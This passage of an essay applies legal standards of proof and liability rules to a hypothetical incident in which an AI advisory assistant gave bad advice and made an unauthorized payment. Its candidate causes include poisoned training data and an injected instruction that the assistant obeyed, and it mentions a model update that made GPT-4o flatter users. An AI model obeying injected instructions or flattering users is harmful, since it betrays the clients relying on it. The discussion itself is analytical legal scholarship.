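Allen and Pardo can accept that the provider should lose at a probability of 0.55. Schwartz and Sober note in *What is Relative Plausibility?* that Allen and Pardo insist a party's single explanation "may be disjunctive", meaning it can join several possibilities with "or". The client could therefore allege "poisoned data or a bad update", which would beat the corrupted entry by 0.55 to 0.25.

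But the provider can do the same. It can answer "a corrupted entry or an injected instruction", which has a probability of 0.45. Once each side has combined all the possibilities that favour it, the two explanations cover everything that could have happened. One explanation then beats the other exactly when its probability is above 0.5, so comparing them is the same test as requiring more than 50% probability.

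The philosopher Martin Smith argues in *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof* that relative plausibility is equivalent to the 50% rule if a claim and its denial both count as accounts of what happened and a more plausible account is never less probable. To avoid this result, Allen and Pardo would have to restrict what counts as an account, and Smith finds no clear reason in their work for doing so. A restriction would also have awkward effects. If each side had to commit to one mechanism, neither the provider nor the client could add up the probabilities of its alternatives, and the client would again have to argue for poisoned data alone.

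Schwartz and Sober object to Allen and Pardo's view that a claimant should win by 0.4 to 0.2. They call it "anti-halfism" because it keeps probability and gives up only the requirement of more than a half. The view makes a practical difference only if jurors knowingly choose between two accounts while believing that a good part of the probability belongs to neither. Jurors may instead ignore the other possibilities, perhaps because the judge has told them not to speculate, or fill the gap with their own guesses. Schwartz and Sober also ask why anybody should *want* jurors to decide this way, given that the explanations nobody offered might favour either side.

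Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, grants that it looks odd to find for a defendant whose account is only half as probable as the claimant's. As a compromise, he proposes keeping the 50% threshold but applying it only to the possibilities in dispute. If the claimant's account has a 40% probability within that set, the alternatives together have 60%, and a court that cares about accuracy should find for the defendant.

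The result then depends on who chooses the set. If the client and the provider agree that the cause was either poisoned data or the corrupted entry, the probability of poisoned data is 0.40/0.65, or 62%, and the client wins. With all four causes in the set, the probability is 40%. Parties to a lawsuit may narrow their dispute this way because they are the ones bound by the judgment. An investigator may not do so, because a hidden command that both sides agreed to ignore could still be in the assistant's files.

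Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, gives qualified support both to relative plausibility, as an account of how people draw conclusions from evidence, and to decision theory, as an account of when a court should act on those conclusions. A fact-finder can compare explanations to judge how strongly the evidence favours the claimant, express the result as rough odds and then apply a threshold. On this view, the comparative method keeps most of its advantages, including its usefulness in suggesting what to check next, but it doesn't determine the standard of proof.

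### When the best explanation is a bad one

*How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?* (Ho, 2019) questions whether legal proof compares each account with specific alternatives, as the theory supposes, rather than with its own denial. The choice of comparison makes a large difference in the advisory case, where poisoned data is a more plausible explanation than the corrupted entry but only two-thirds as probable as the data being clean.

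American procedure offers some support for the doubt. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility*, a lawyer's critique of the theory, points out that judges can dismiss a claim before trial because the claimant's evidence is too weak, without considering whether the defendant's is any better. Judge Jack Weinstein did so in litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange and over silicone breast implants. In Pennsylvania, a claimant loses if her own experts flatly contradict each other on an essential point, however weak the defence is. A client who called one expert to blame the training data and another to blame the update might lose under this rule. Schachtman Law concludes that a claimant whose account is 40% probable loses to a defendant whose account is 30% probable. Allen and Pardo could reply that early dismissal only removes hopeless claims and that juries compare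 accounts in the rest, but some claims would still fail without any comparison.

The best-known English decision on the problem is the House of Lords' *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985). The *Popi M* was a cargo ship built in 1952 and in very poor condition by 1976. Later repairs were unmethodical, and her hull plating was still worn thin. On 29 July 1978 she left Rouen for Yemen with a cargo of bagged sugar. She had a few rough days in the Bay of Biscay, then light winds and calm seas. On the morning of 5 August, off the coast of Algeria, there was a loud noise, and water poured into the engine room through a hole that ran about two metres up her port side.

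Flooding in the engine room alone would not have sunk the ship, but the water spread to the two holds at the stern because an engineer had not fully closed a watertight door and unfinished maintenance had left valves missing from the bilge lines. A British tanker picked up the crew. The ship sank that evening in water too deep for a diver to examine the hole.

The owners claimed on insurance that covered "perils of the sea", so they had to say what peril had made a hole in a ship on a calm day. They argued that it had hit a submerged submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear, and their expert proposed a detailed account of how the plating had failed. After a 12-day trial, Mr Justice Bingham effectively ruled out that account. That left him to choose between a submarine, which he had several good reasons to think improbable, and wear and tear that had acted in some way nobody could identify.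 He chose the submarine, and the owners won again in the Court of Appeal.

The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Brandon compared Bingham's reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. That rule works only if the detective knows all the relevant facts, and the best evidence in this case was at the bottom of the Mediterranean. Lord Brandon also thought it made no sense for a judge to regard an event as extremely improbable and still find that it had more likely than not occurred. Bingham had felt obliged to choose between two theories. But the owners carried the burden of proof throughout, and the insurers did not have to prove any theory, so Bingham had a third option, which was to find that the evidence left the cause in doubt and the owners had not proved their case.

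Invented odds help explain why the elimination failed. Suppose the chance of a submarine hitting a ship on such a voyage was one in a million, and the chance of a hull in that state giving way for some undiscovered reason was one in ten thousand. If those are the only possible causes of the hole, the undiscovered reason is a hundred times as probable as the submarine. Ruling out one way the plating might have given way does little to change that ratio.

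Supporters of relative plausibility might say that they would have reached the same result, because "the old hull gave way, and nobody can establish how" is also an explanation, and a better one than the submarine. That seems right. But if a defendant may answer a specific theory with such a vague one, the defendant's explanation is close to a bare denial, and comparing the two explanations is again close to asking whether the specific theory is more than 50% probable.

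### When elimination is enough

A court can still reach a conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, as in the Court of Appeal case *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013). In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes. The council, which owned the centre, blamed Michael Nulty, an electrical engineer who had been working there alone, for dropping a cigarette end. It claimed £2 million, the limit of his insurance. The insurer's main theory was that the fire had started at a disused but still live electric cable that an earlier operator had left on the site.

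The trial judge ruled out an intruder and any smoker other than Nulty. Neither of the remaining causes seemed likely on its own. Nulty had trained as a firefighter, knew that smoking was forbidden in the building and had denied doing it in a statement before he died. The cable theory was far less plausible. The surviving version required a rat to have gnawed through thick, tough insulation, and somebody to have moved the bared section against metal during a power cut. The returning power then had to set waste smouldering, and the cable had to stay live for more than half an hour afterwards. The judge found for the council.

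On appeal, Lord Justice Toulson corrected one step in the trial judge's reasoning. The judge had written that if every other cause was very much less likely, the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause. The Court of Appeal held that there is no such rule. Ruling out the alternatives may well persuade a court to accept the remaining explanation, but the court must still ask whether that explanation is more likely than not to be true. The Court of Appeal found that the cigarette theory met this test. There was no physical obstacle to it, and the only objection was that Nulty would have been acting out of character.

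The result is consistent with *The Popi M*, because the judge in *Nulty* could list the possible causes with some confidence, while nobody could do so for the hole in the ship, which had never been examined. Suppose that a careful man had a one in ten thousand chance of starting a fire with a cigarette that afternoon, and that the chain of events involving the cable had a chance of one in a million. If there was a fire and only those two causes could explain it, the probability that the cigarette caused it is 99%. An event can be very unlikely beforehand and almost certain once the evidence is in, and the threshold applies to the probability given the evidence. The High Court in *Nash* quotes a related point that Lord Justice Sedley made in an earlier case, that life is full of highly improbable events that have undoubtedly happened.

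Toulson, however, did not want judges to calculate probabilities. Counsel for the council had argued that if a list of causes is complete, a judge can give each a probability and look for one above 50%. Toulson called this unsound, and said that one cannot properly speak of a 25% chance that something *has* happened, because either it has or it hasn't. This is not a good argument, because an investigator who gives poisoned data a probability of 0.40 is describing the state of the evidence, and knows that the data were either poisoned or not. Toulson's warning about "pseudo-mathematics" is more convincing, since the numbers in a real case would often be guesses.

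In his version of the test, the case for believing in the suggested cause must be stronger than the case for not believing in it. He explained that not believing includes having no view, so a court may decline to accept a cause because it knows too little, without having to find the cause improbable.

### How much evidence is enough

The probability of an explanation does not show how much evidence it is based on. The figure of 0.55 for the provider could come from the advisory firm's records alone, before anyone has looked at the training data, or from a year of inconclusive tests on the model. The evidence has more weight in the second case, and Nance argues that proof depends on weight as well as probability. In his view, a court should apply the threshold only when the evidence is as complete as the parties could reasonably have made it.

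The advisory figures show how much waiting for more evidence can reduce mistakes. If the court decides now, it finds for the client and has a 45% chance of being wrong. Suppose an audit could establish for certain whether the data were poisoned. There is a 40% chance that it would find poisoned examples, in which case the court would correctly find for the client. If it found none, the probability that the update was the cause would be 0.15/0.60, or 25%, so the court would find for the provider and be wrong a quarter of the time. The overall chance of a mistake would fall to 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. Applying the threshold before the audit would minimise mistakes on the existing evidence, but it would produce three times as many as waiting.

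English judges take gaps in the evidence into account without measuring them. *Nash* quotes *Graves v Brouwer*, an appeal over a house fire in which the judges criticised a finding for the claimant. They said the trial judge had paid too little attention to what was unknown because there had been no adequate forensic investigation after the fire, and that it was permissible to conclude that the claimant could not prove the cause. That conclusion is reasonable when the claimant could have investigated and didn't, but much less so when the defendant holds the evidence.

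### Whether 50% is both too low and too high

Martin Smith rejects the 50% rule altogether. He accepts the usual verdict in the blue bus case, and would do so even if the company's market share were 95%. So he thinks a probability above 50% is not always enough for proof. More surprisingly, he also claims that it is not always necessary.

In his example, 95% of the buses in a town belong to the Blue-Bus company and 5% to the Red-Bus company. A bus damages somebody's property, and a witness who saw it briefly in fading light says it was a Red-Bus bus. Such a witness identifies the company correctly 76% of the time and wrongly 8% of the time, and otherwise cannot tell. In 10,000 accidents of this kind, 500 would involve Red-Bus buses, and the witness would correctly name Red-Bus in 380 of them. The other 9,500 would involve Blue-Bus buses, and the witness would wrongly name Red-Bus in 760 of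 them. The witness would therefore name Red-Bus 1,140 times in total and be right 380 times, so the probability that this witness is right is one in three.

Smith thinks the claimant should win anyway. He argues that if the market shares alone cannot prove a case against Blue-Bus, a court that treats the parties equally cannot let Red-Bus use the same figures to escape liability. Without those figures, the witness's testimony is enough to prove the claim. He adds that if the bus was a Blue-Bus bus, the testimony needs an explanation, and Red-Bus has no evidence that the witness lied or misremembered. Red-Bus must therefore either leave the testimony unexplained or make up an explanation. The claimant's account has neither fault, and Smith suggests that a claim should succeed when the account behind it is the most complete and least arbitrary one available.

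This goes further than Allen and Pardo, who expect the more plausible account to be the more probable one. Smith reports a dilemma that Nance has posed for them. If plausibility follows probability, their theory risks turning into the 50% rule. If it doesn't, courts would be rewarding good storytelling. Smith accepts that plausibility doesn't follow probability but denies that courts would then be rewarding storytelling, because completeness and arbitrariness depend on how an account fits the evidence, not on how entertaining it is.

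Smith's answer is reasonable, but over those 1,140 cases a court that followed it would make 760 mistakes, while a court that applied the threshold would make 380. Another explanation of why market share is not enough would sacrifice less accuracy. Bus companies have timetables, drivers and repair records, so a claimant who produces only a percentage has left obvious evidence unexamined. A court could dismiss the claim because the evidence lacks weight and still let the market shares count against a doubtful witness. This explanation doesn't cover a claimant who searched thoroughly and found nothing but the 95%, because the court could not then reject the claim for lack of weight.

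### A minimum standard for the best explanation

English judges have sometimes required an explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. The trial judge in *Nash* thought that the claimant's version had to be more likely than any competing version, and that even then it would not discharge the burden of proof if it was too inherently improbable. The High Court called this a usual route, but held that a judge may instead ask directly whether the claimant's version is more likely than not.

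In a 2008 appeal over a fire involving a Lexus, which *Nash* also quotes, Lord Justice Thomas said that if an event has only three possible causes, a judge may accept the most probable one as long as it is "not improbable". This wording leaves open how improbable a cause must be before the judge has to reject it. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the most probable cause is still more likely than not to be wrong. The judge must reject it if "improbable" means below 50%, but may accept it if the word means something like "far-fetched".

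If an explanation must have a probability above 50% to be accepted, comparing it with its rivals is unnecessary, because it is already more probable than any of them. A lower minimum needs a reason. Under the earlier formula for when to act, a minimum of 40% is right only if dismissing a sound claim is one and a half times as bad as upholding an unsound one. Anyone proposing that minimum would have to defend the ratio, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that the two mistakes are equally bad in a civil case.

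The standard would also have to specify what must meet the minimum probability. In court, that should be the claim the law requires, such as a defect on the provider's side, and the calculation should include explanations nobody offered. For an investigator choosing a repair, it should be the mechanism.

Where numbers would be guesswork, the condition could instead be that the explanation accounts for the main facts without relying on an event for which there is no independent evidence. The submarine fails this test because nothing except the hole suggested that a submarine had been there. Nulty's cigarette is a closer case, but he was at least in the right place at the right time, and the investigators had found a cigarette end near where he was working.

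The poisoned-data explanation would also fail while the firm's records are the only evidence, because nobody has yet found a poisoned example. The client could fix this only by having the training data audited, and the provider holds that data.

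## The case for shifting the burden of proof instead

Some lawyers and legislators think the standard of proof matters less than who has to meet it. The client has to show what went wrong inside a model they have never seen, while the provider, which could check its own training data, can win without presenting any evidence. A lower standard would let the client win more often, but on the same poor evidence. They think the law should require the provider to hand over the evidence it has, and that the provider should lose if the cause still cannot be found.

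Moving the burden of proof does little by itself where the standard is just above 50%. If the probability that the data were poisoned is 0.40, the provider wins whether the client has to prove that they were poisoned or the provider has to prove that they were clean. The result changes only if the evidence is evenly balanced or the court knows too little to say which way it points. In *The Popi M*, the court had too little evidence, and the insurers would probably have lost instead of the owners if they had carried the burden. Moving the burden has a much larger effect in a country like Germany, where proving a fact takes much more than showing that it is probable. Placing the burden on the party with the records also gives that party a reason to produce them.

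### Inferring fault or a defect from the accident

Common-law courts have long helped claimants who cannot say exactly what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street, who could not explain how it had come loose. The court held that a barrel does not fall out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that the merchant had to prove any facts that suggested otherwise. This became the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. In its usual American form, the claimant must show that such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused this one, and that the claimant did not bring it about. In most states the jury may then infer negligence but does not have to. In California the jury must presume negligence unless the defendant offers evidence against it.

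The requirement of control is the main obstacle for the defrauded client. The provider controlled the training data and the updates but not the retrieval store, and on the earlier assumptions the probability that its carelessness caused the bad advice is only 0.39. The client might do better by suing the provider and the advisory firm together. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The Supreme Court of California required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. If the firm was careless in 80% of the cases with a corrupted entry and in half of those with an injected instruction, the probability that somebody's carelessness caused the bad advice is 0.69. But *Ybarra* involved a team caring for an unconscious man, and a judge might not treat a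 software company and its customer the same way.

The malfunction doctrine applies similar reasoning to products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a court may infer a defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The claimant doesn't have to identify the defect or prove carelessness, but usually has to address obvious alternatives such as misuse or later tampering. A corrupted document in the firm's store is one such alternative, so the doctrine would give the client a weak case against the provider over the advice. It fits the unauthorized payment much better, because a check that should have blocked the payment let it through, which suggests a defect in the tool regardless of what had changed the advice. However, American product liability law usually excludes purely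 financial losses, so the doctrine would be more useful to someone physically injured by an AI system.

### When the evidence has gone

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. Because the goldsmith did not produce the stones, the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting. Courts still make this kind of assumption, called an adverse inference, against a party that has lost or destroyed evidence.

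Suppose the provider deleted the old model and its fine-tuning data after the client complained. How strongly this suggests that the data was poisoned depends on whether a provider with clean data would have done the same. If 30% of providers with poisoned data would delete the model and data, and 10% of those with clean data would, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability of poisoned data rises from 0.40 to 0.67. If every provider deletes old models on the same schedule, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.40. Similarly, when a party in an American federal court has lost electronic records that it should have kept, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can order milder remedies. The inference also can't be drawn against a provider that never recorded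 the relevant information, unless the law required it to keep records.

### Several possible culprits

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it had come from. Each explanation had a probability of about 0.5, so he could not have met an absolute threshold against either man. Relative plausibility would not have helped him either, because the two explanations were equally plausible. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. The case is the best argument for shifting the burden, because the only doubt was which of the two careless men had caused the injury.

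To use this rule, known as alternative liability, the client would have to prove that the firm and the provider were both careless and that one of them caused the loss. The firm may have skipped a review of its retrieval store, and the provider may have failed to screen its training data. But there is also a 0.20 probability that the assistant obeyed an injected instruction, and perhaps neither party was to blame for that.

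The same court adapted the rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court would not apply *Summers* as it stood, because the company that made them might not be among those she had sued. It held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. Market share is used here to divide the damages, whereas in the blue bus case it is used to prove who did the harm. If the shares are accurate, each company pays for roughly the harm its own pills caused across all the cases.

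Market shares would not help the defrauded client, who knows which company's model the assistant used. A court could extend the principle from makers to causes, and order the provider to pay 55% of a $100,000 loss because there is a 55% chance that the trouble began on its side. Over a thousand such cases the provider would pay $55 million, which equals the harm it caused if the figures are right. Each award would still be wrong, since the provider should have paid either everything or nothing. American courts have mostly confined *Sindell* to identical products such as DES, so this would be a large extension.

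### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines several of these tools and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to support the plausibility of the claim can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants in a similar way. According to the recitals, which set out the reasons for the rules, in the text as adopted, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it holds. This would be useful in AI cases because an injured person could do little with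 a model's raw logs.

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then adds presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

| What has happened, or what the claimant has shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
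| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Several rows resemble the older doctrines. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which is similar to the accident in *Byrne*. Under the recitals, a product also breaks a safety rule if it lacks a legally required means of logging, which covers cases where the manufacturer never kept the evidence.

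The last row matters most for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and they treat a causal link as complex if proving it would mean explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulties are excessive but need not prove it. They must still show that the product was *likely* to be defective or, if causation is the difficulty, that the defect is a *likely* cause of the damage.

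The directive does not define "likely". According to the recitals, national standards often require a high degree of probability, and "likely" is meant to be easier to prove. That would be a real change in Germany, where the 70% probability that was not enough for the patient in the 1998 case would surely count as likely. In Ireland, which uses the balance of probabilities, a claimant who shows a probability above 50% wins without any presumption. If "likely" includes lower probabilities, such as 40%, the manufacturer could rebut the presumption by pointing to the other 60%. So the rule would help an Irish claimant mainly when there was too little evidence for the judge to form a view.

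National laws may make the meaning less clear. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) summarises the Austrian draft as requiring a defect or causal link to be likely, and the Hungarian law as requiring the claimant to demonstrate it "plausibly". Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding language for "excessive difficulties". The directive forbids member states from adopting stricter or looser rules than its own unless it says otherwise, so the courts may have to decide whether these versions are valid.

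### Who can use the directive

The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Under the recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, so the defrauded client could not claim under the directive, even with a poisoned example as evidence.

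Suppose instead that a company built the same model into a home insulin pump that consults a library of medical guidance, and the pump gave a patient a dangerous overdose. The four possible causes and their probabilities are as before. The pump's manufacturer is liable for defective components that it integrated, so the patient can add together the probabilities of the poisoned data, the update and, if the manufacturer maintains the library, the corrupted entry, for a total of 0.80. The total rises to 1 if obeying a hidden command is itself a defect, which is arguable because the recitals treat a cybersecurity vulnerability as a possible defect. The patient doesn't have to prove which cause it was, though the manufacturer may have to if it wants to recover its money from the model's provider.

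The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although the recitals treat a substantial software update as making a new product available. Member states have to write the rules into national law by the same date. In late summer 2026 Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no known progress. Slovakia has since finished, but Wolf Theiss reported in late November that Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania had not.

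### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered the defrauded client's kind of loss. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the proposal covered any damage that national law compensates and any victim, including companies.

The proposal divided causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output and one from the output to the damage. The court would have presumed only the first, and the claimant would still have had to prove the second. *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022) explains that the presumption applied only if the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant could prove the breach, or the court could presume it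 if the defendant had disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.

The defrauded client would therefore have had to show that the provider had broken a legal duty, such as a duty to check its training data, and that this had probably affected the advice. The court would then have presumed a causal link between the breach and the advice, which the provider could have tried to rebut by pointing to the corrupted entry. The presumption would have helped with causation, but only for a client who could already prove the breach.

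The proposal never came to a vote of the full Parliament. Lawmakers suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act, and in early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). In May, Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The Commission formally withdrew it in October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In December the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, which Bertuzzi (2025) judged had probably ended the proposal for good (*Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

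Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI governance. Socialists and Greens wanted the liability rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anybody. The centre-right Swede Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, and accused the other side of demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to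 Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said the AI Act and the new product liability rules covered some of the same issues.

The split does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, the centre-right German who had led Parliament's work on the proposal, had warned of a "Wild West", according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In the October debate he called for liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime. The critics of the withdrawal are right that existing rules do not fill the gap. The Parliament Magazine's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* argues that the product directive covers different kinds of damage, and the defrauded client's loss is a clear example of damage it leaves out.

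### What strict liability leaves to prove

Some people would go further and remove the need to prove fault for the most dangerous systems. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. A study it published in July 2025 found both directives insufficient and recommended a dedicated strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*.

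Strict liability would make the client's case easier, since the client could then pass the 50% threshold by relying on either the poisoned data or the update. But the client would still have to prove causation. The claim in *Nash* failed on causation even though it did not depend on anybody's carelessness. Van Sparrentak's phone charger example makes strict liability look simpler than it is, because everyone in it already knows that the charger exploded.

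How much the claimant still has to prove depends on what the defendant is liable for. If the defendant is liable for defects, the claimant must connect the harm to a defect. If an operator is liable for all harm its AI system does, it no longer matters which of the four causes was responsible, because each would have caused the loss through the assistant. The client would only have to prove that the assistant's advice or payment caused the loss, and that they would not have bought the fraudulent product anyway. However, the firm would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong and the provider's data were at fault, and would then have to try to recover the money from the provider.

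### Paying for harm that somebody else caused

The main objection to presumptions is that they can make a company pay for harm it did not cause. Suppose a country with a very high standard of proof applied a rule like the one in the last row of the table to financial losses, and its courts treated a probability of 0.40 as likely. The provider could rebut the presumption only by proving to that high standard that its data were clean. If it could not, it would pay the thousand defrauded clients a total of $100 million, although poisoned data had caused only $40 million of their losses.

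Supporters can reply that the provider can find out what caused the harm. If an audit costs $10,000 per claim and gives a certain answer, the provider would spend at most $10 million on audits to avoid $60 million in wrong payments, and the courts would then decide every case correctly. This reply is convincing when the evidence exists and the defendant has it. It fails when even the developer cannot find the cause, as OpenAI initially could not when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. The presumption then only moves the loss to the provider. That may still be justified, since a large company can spread the cost through its prices or insurance and a defrauded client usually can't, but it doesn't help establish what happened.

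Some presumptions are also easier for a company to avoid than others. A company that discloses its evidence, keeps the required logs and follows the safety rules is unlikely to trigger the presumptions in the first two rows of the table. The presumption based on technical complexity is harder to avoid, because any large model is complex, however careful its developer is.

The other objection, which Kokalari's remarks about European developers reflect, is that liability drives useful products off the market. In the 1980s, several manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines for the United States because of lawsuits, and Congress created a compensation fund paid for by a tax on each dose. In the example, a provider that earned $70 million from its assistant would keep selling it if it had to pay for the $40 million of harm its data caused, but would withdraw it if it had to pay $100 million.

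Too little liability also does harm. A provider that never had to pay would keep selling an assistant that earned $30 million and did $40 million of harm, and would have less reason to check its data. McCormick regards the proposed presumption of a breach as a strong incentive to comply. Nobody can yet measure either effect under the new directive, because its rules are too recent to have produced any judgments. But the objection is mainly to making a company pay the full loss in every doubtful case. If the court instead ordered the provider to pay 40% of each client's loss, as an extension of *Sindell* would allow, the provider would pay $40 million in total and keep selling the assistant.

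## The case for graded findings in safety investigations

A safety investigator doesn't have to give judgment, unlike a court, which must do so even if it shifts the burden of proof or divides the damages. Many accident investigators think it is a mistake to pick a single explanation. They would rather list every contributing factor and state how confident they are in each. Investigators of the advisory assistant incident could then report that the faulty payment check almost certainly contributed and that the poisoned data was at most a plausible factor.

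### How aviation separates safety from blame

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for aircraft accident investigations. Under these rules, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex still calls for investigators to determine causes, and many of them dislike the word because lawyers and journalists read it as fault. According to *Removal of causes in final reports* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay have either never used "causes" in their final reports or have stopped. Annex 13 now also defines "contributing factors".

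The United States has kept the older language. Federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the cause or "probable cause" of an accident. It also bars the use of any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a suit for damages arising from that accident. The ban covers the Board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but the Board's regulations allow litigants to use its investigators' factual reports.

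If the evidence doesn't support any one cause, the Board can leave the cause undetermined. In March 1991 a Boeing 737, United Airlines flight 585, rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The Board's 1992 report named two likely explanations, a fault in the aircraft's controls and a violent air disturbance, but did not choose between them. After another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, a long investigation showed that a valve in the rudder system could jam and push the rudder the wrong way. In 2001 the Board revised its finding on flight 585 and blamed the rudder. A court hearing a claim in 1992 would have had to decide it on the evidence then available.

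### How sure the Australian investigators have to be

Most safety bodies have not said how sure they must be before they call something a factor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, sea and rail accidents, is an exception. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), by Michael Walker and Kym Bills, defines a contributing safety factor as an event or condition that increased risk and that passes at least one of three tests. If it had been absent, then probably

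- there would have been no accident,
- the harm would have been avoided or milder, or
- some other factor already counted as contributing would not have arisen.

The requirement of increased risk removes trivial but-for causes. If a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work and the delayed train hits a bus at a level crossing, punctuality would have prevented the collision. But lateness doesn't make trains more dangerous, so the ATSB would not list it.

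On the ATSB's scale, "probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%. The ATSB first set the figure at 75%, then lowered it in 2007 to match the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses. If we use the illustrative figures and assume a 95% chance that a sound check would have stopped the unauthorized payment, the scale gives these results for the advisory assistant.

| Possible finding | Probability | Wording on the scale | Contributing factor? |
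|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty check let the payment through | 0.95 | Very likely | Yes |
| Poisoned data changed the advice | 0.40 | About as likely as not | No |
| A corrupted retrieval entry changed it | 0.25 | Unlikely | No |
| An injected instruction changed it | 0.20 | Unlikely | No |
| A model update changed it | 0.15 | Unlikely | No |

The ATSB deliberately leaves "the most likely explanation" off its scale. The phrase ranks one explanation above others without indicating how likely any of them is, which is the main complaint against relative plausibility. The ATSB's threshold is also stricter than a civil court's. When the search of the firm's records raised the probability of the corrupted entry to 0.57, a court could have accepted the entry as the cause, but the ATSB could not have listed it as a contributing factor.

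The investigators must also have enough evidence to estimate a likelihood. If they don't, the ATSB tells them to say so, and not to write "unlikely" when they mean "unknown". In May 2005 a small airliner crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland, killing all 15 people on board. The investigators had no cockpit voice recording, so the ATSB decided that it could not find that poor teamwork between the pilots had played a part, though many experts might have thought it probably had. If nobody had yet examined the provider's training data, a careful investigator might likewise leave out the last four rows of the table and report that the reason for the change in advice was undetermined.

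### Proving one link at a time

The third test allows the ATSB to work backwards from the accident, one link at a time. Suppose a ship runs aground because its tired first mate made an error. If there is a 67% chance that the shift roster caused the fatigue and a 67% chance that the fatigue caused the error, the roster passes the test. Yet the chance that the roster led to the error could be as low as 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%. A court or a coroner would ask about the roster's connection to the grounding itself and could reject the roster as a cause.

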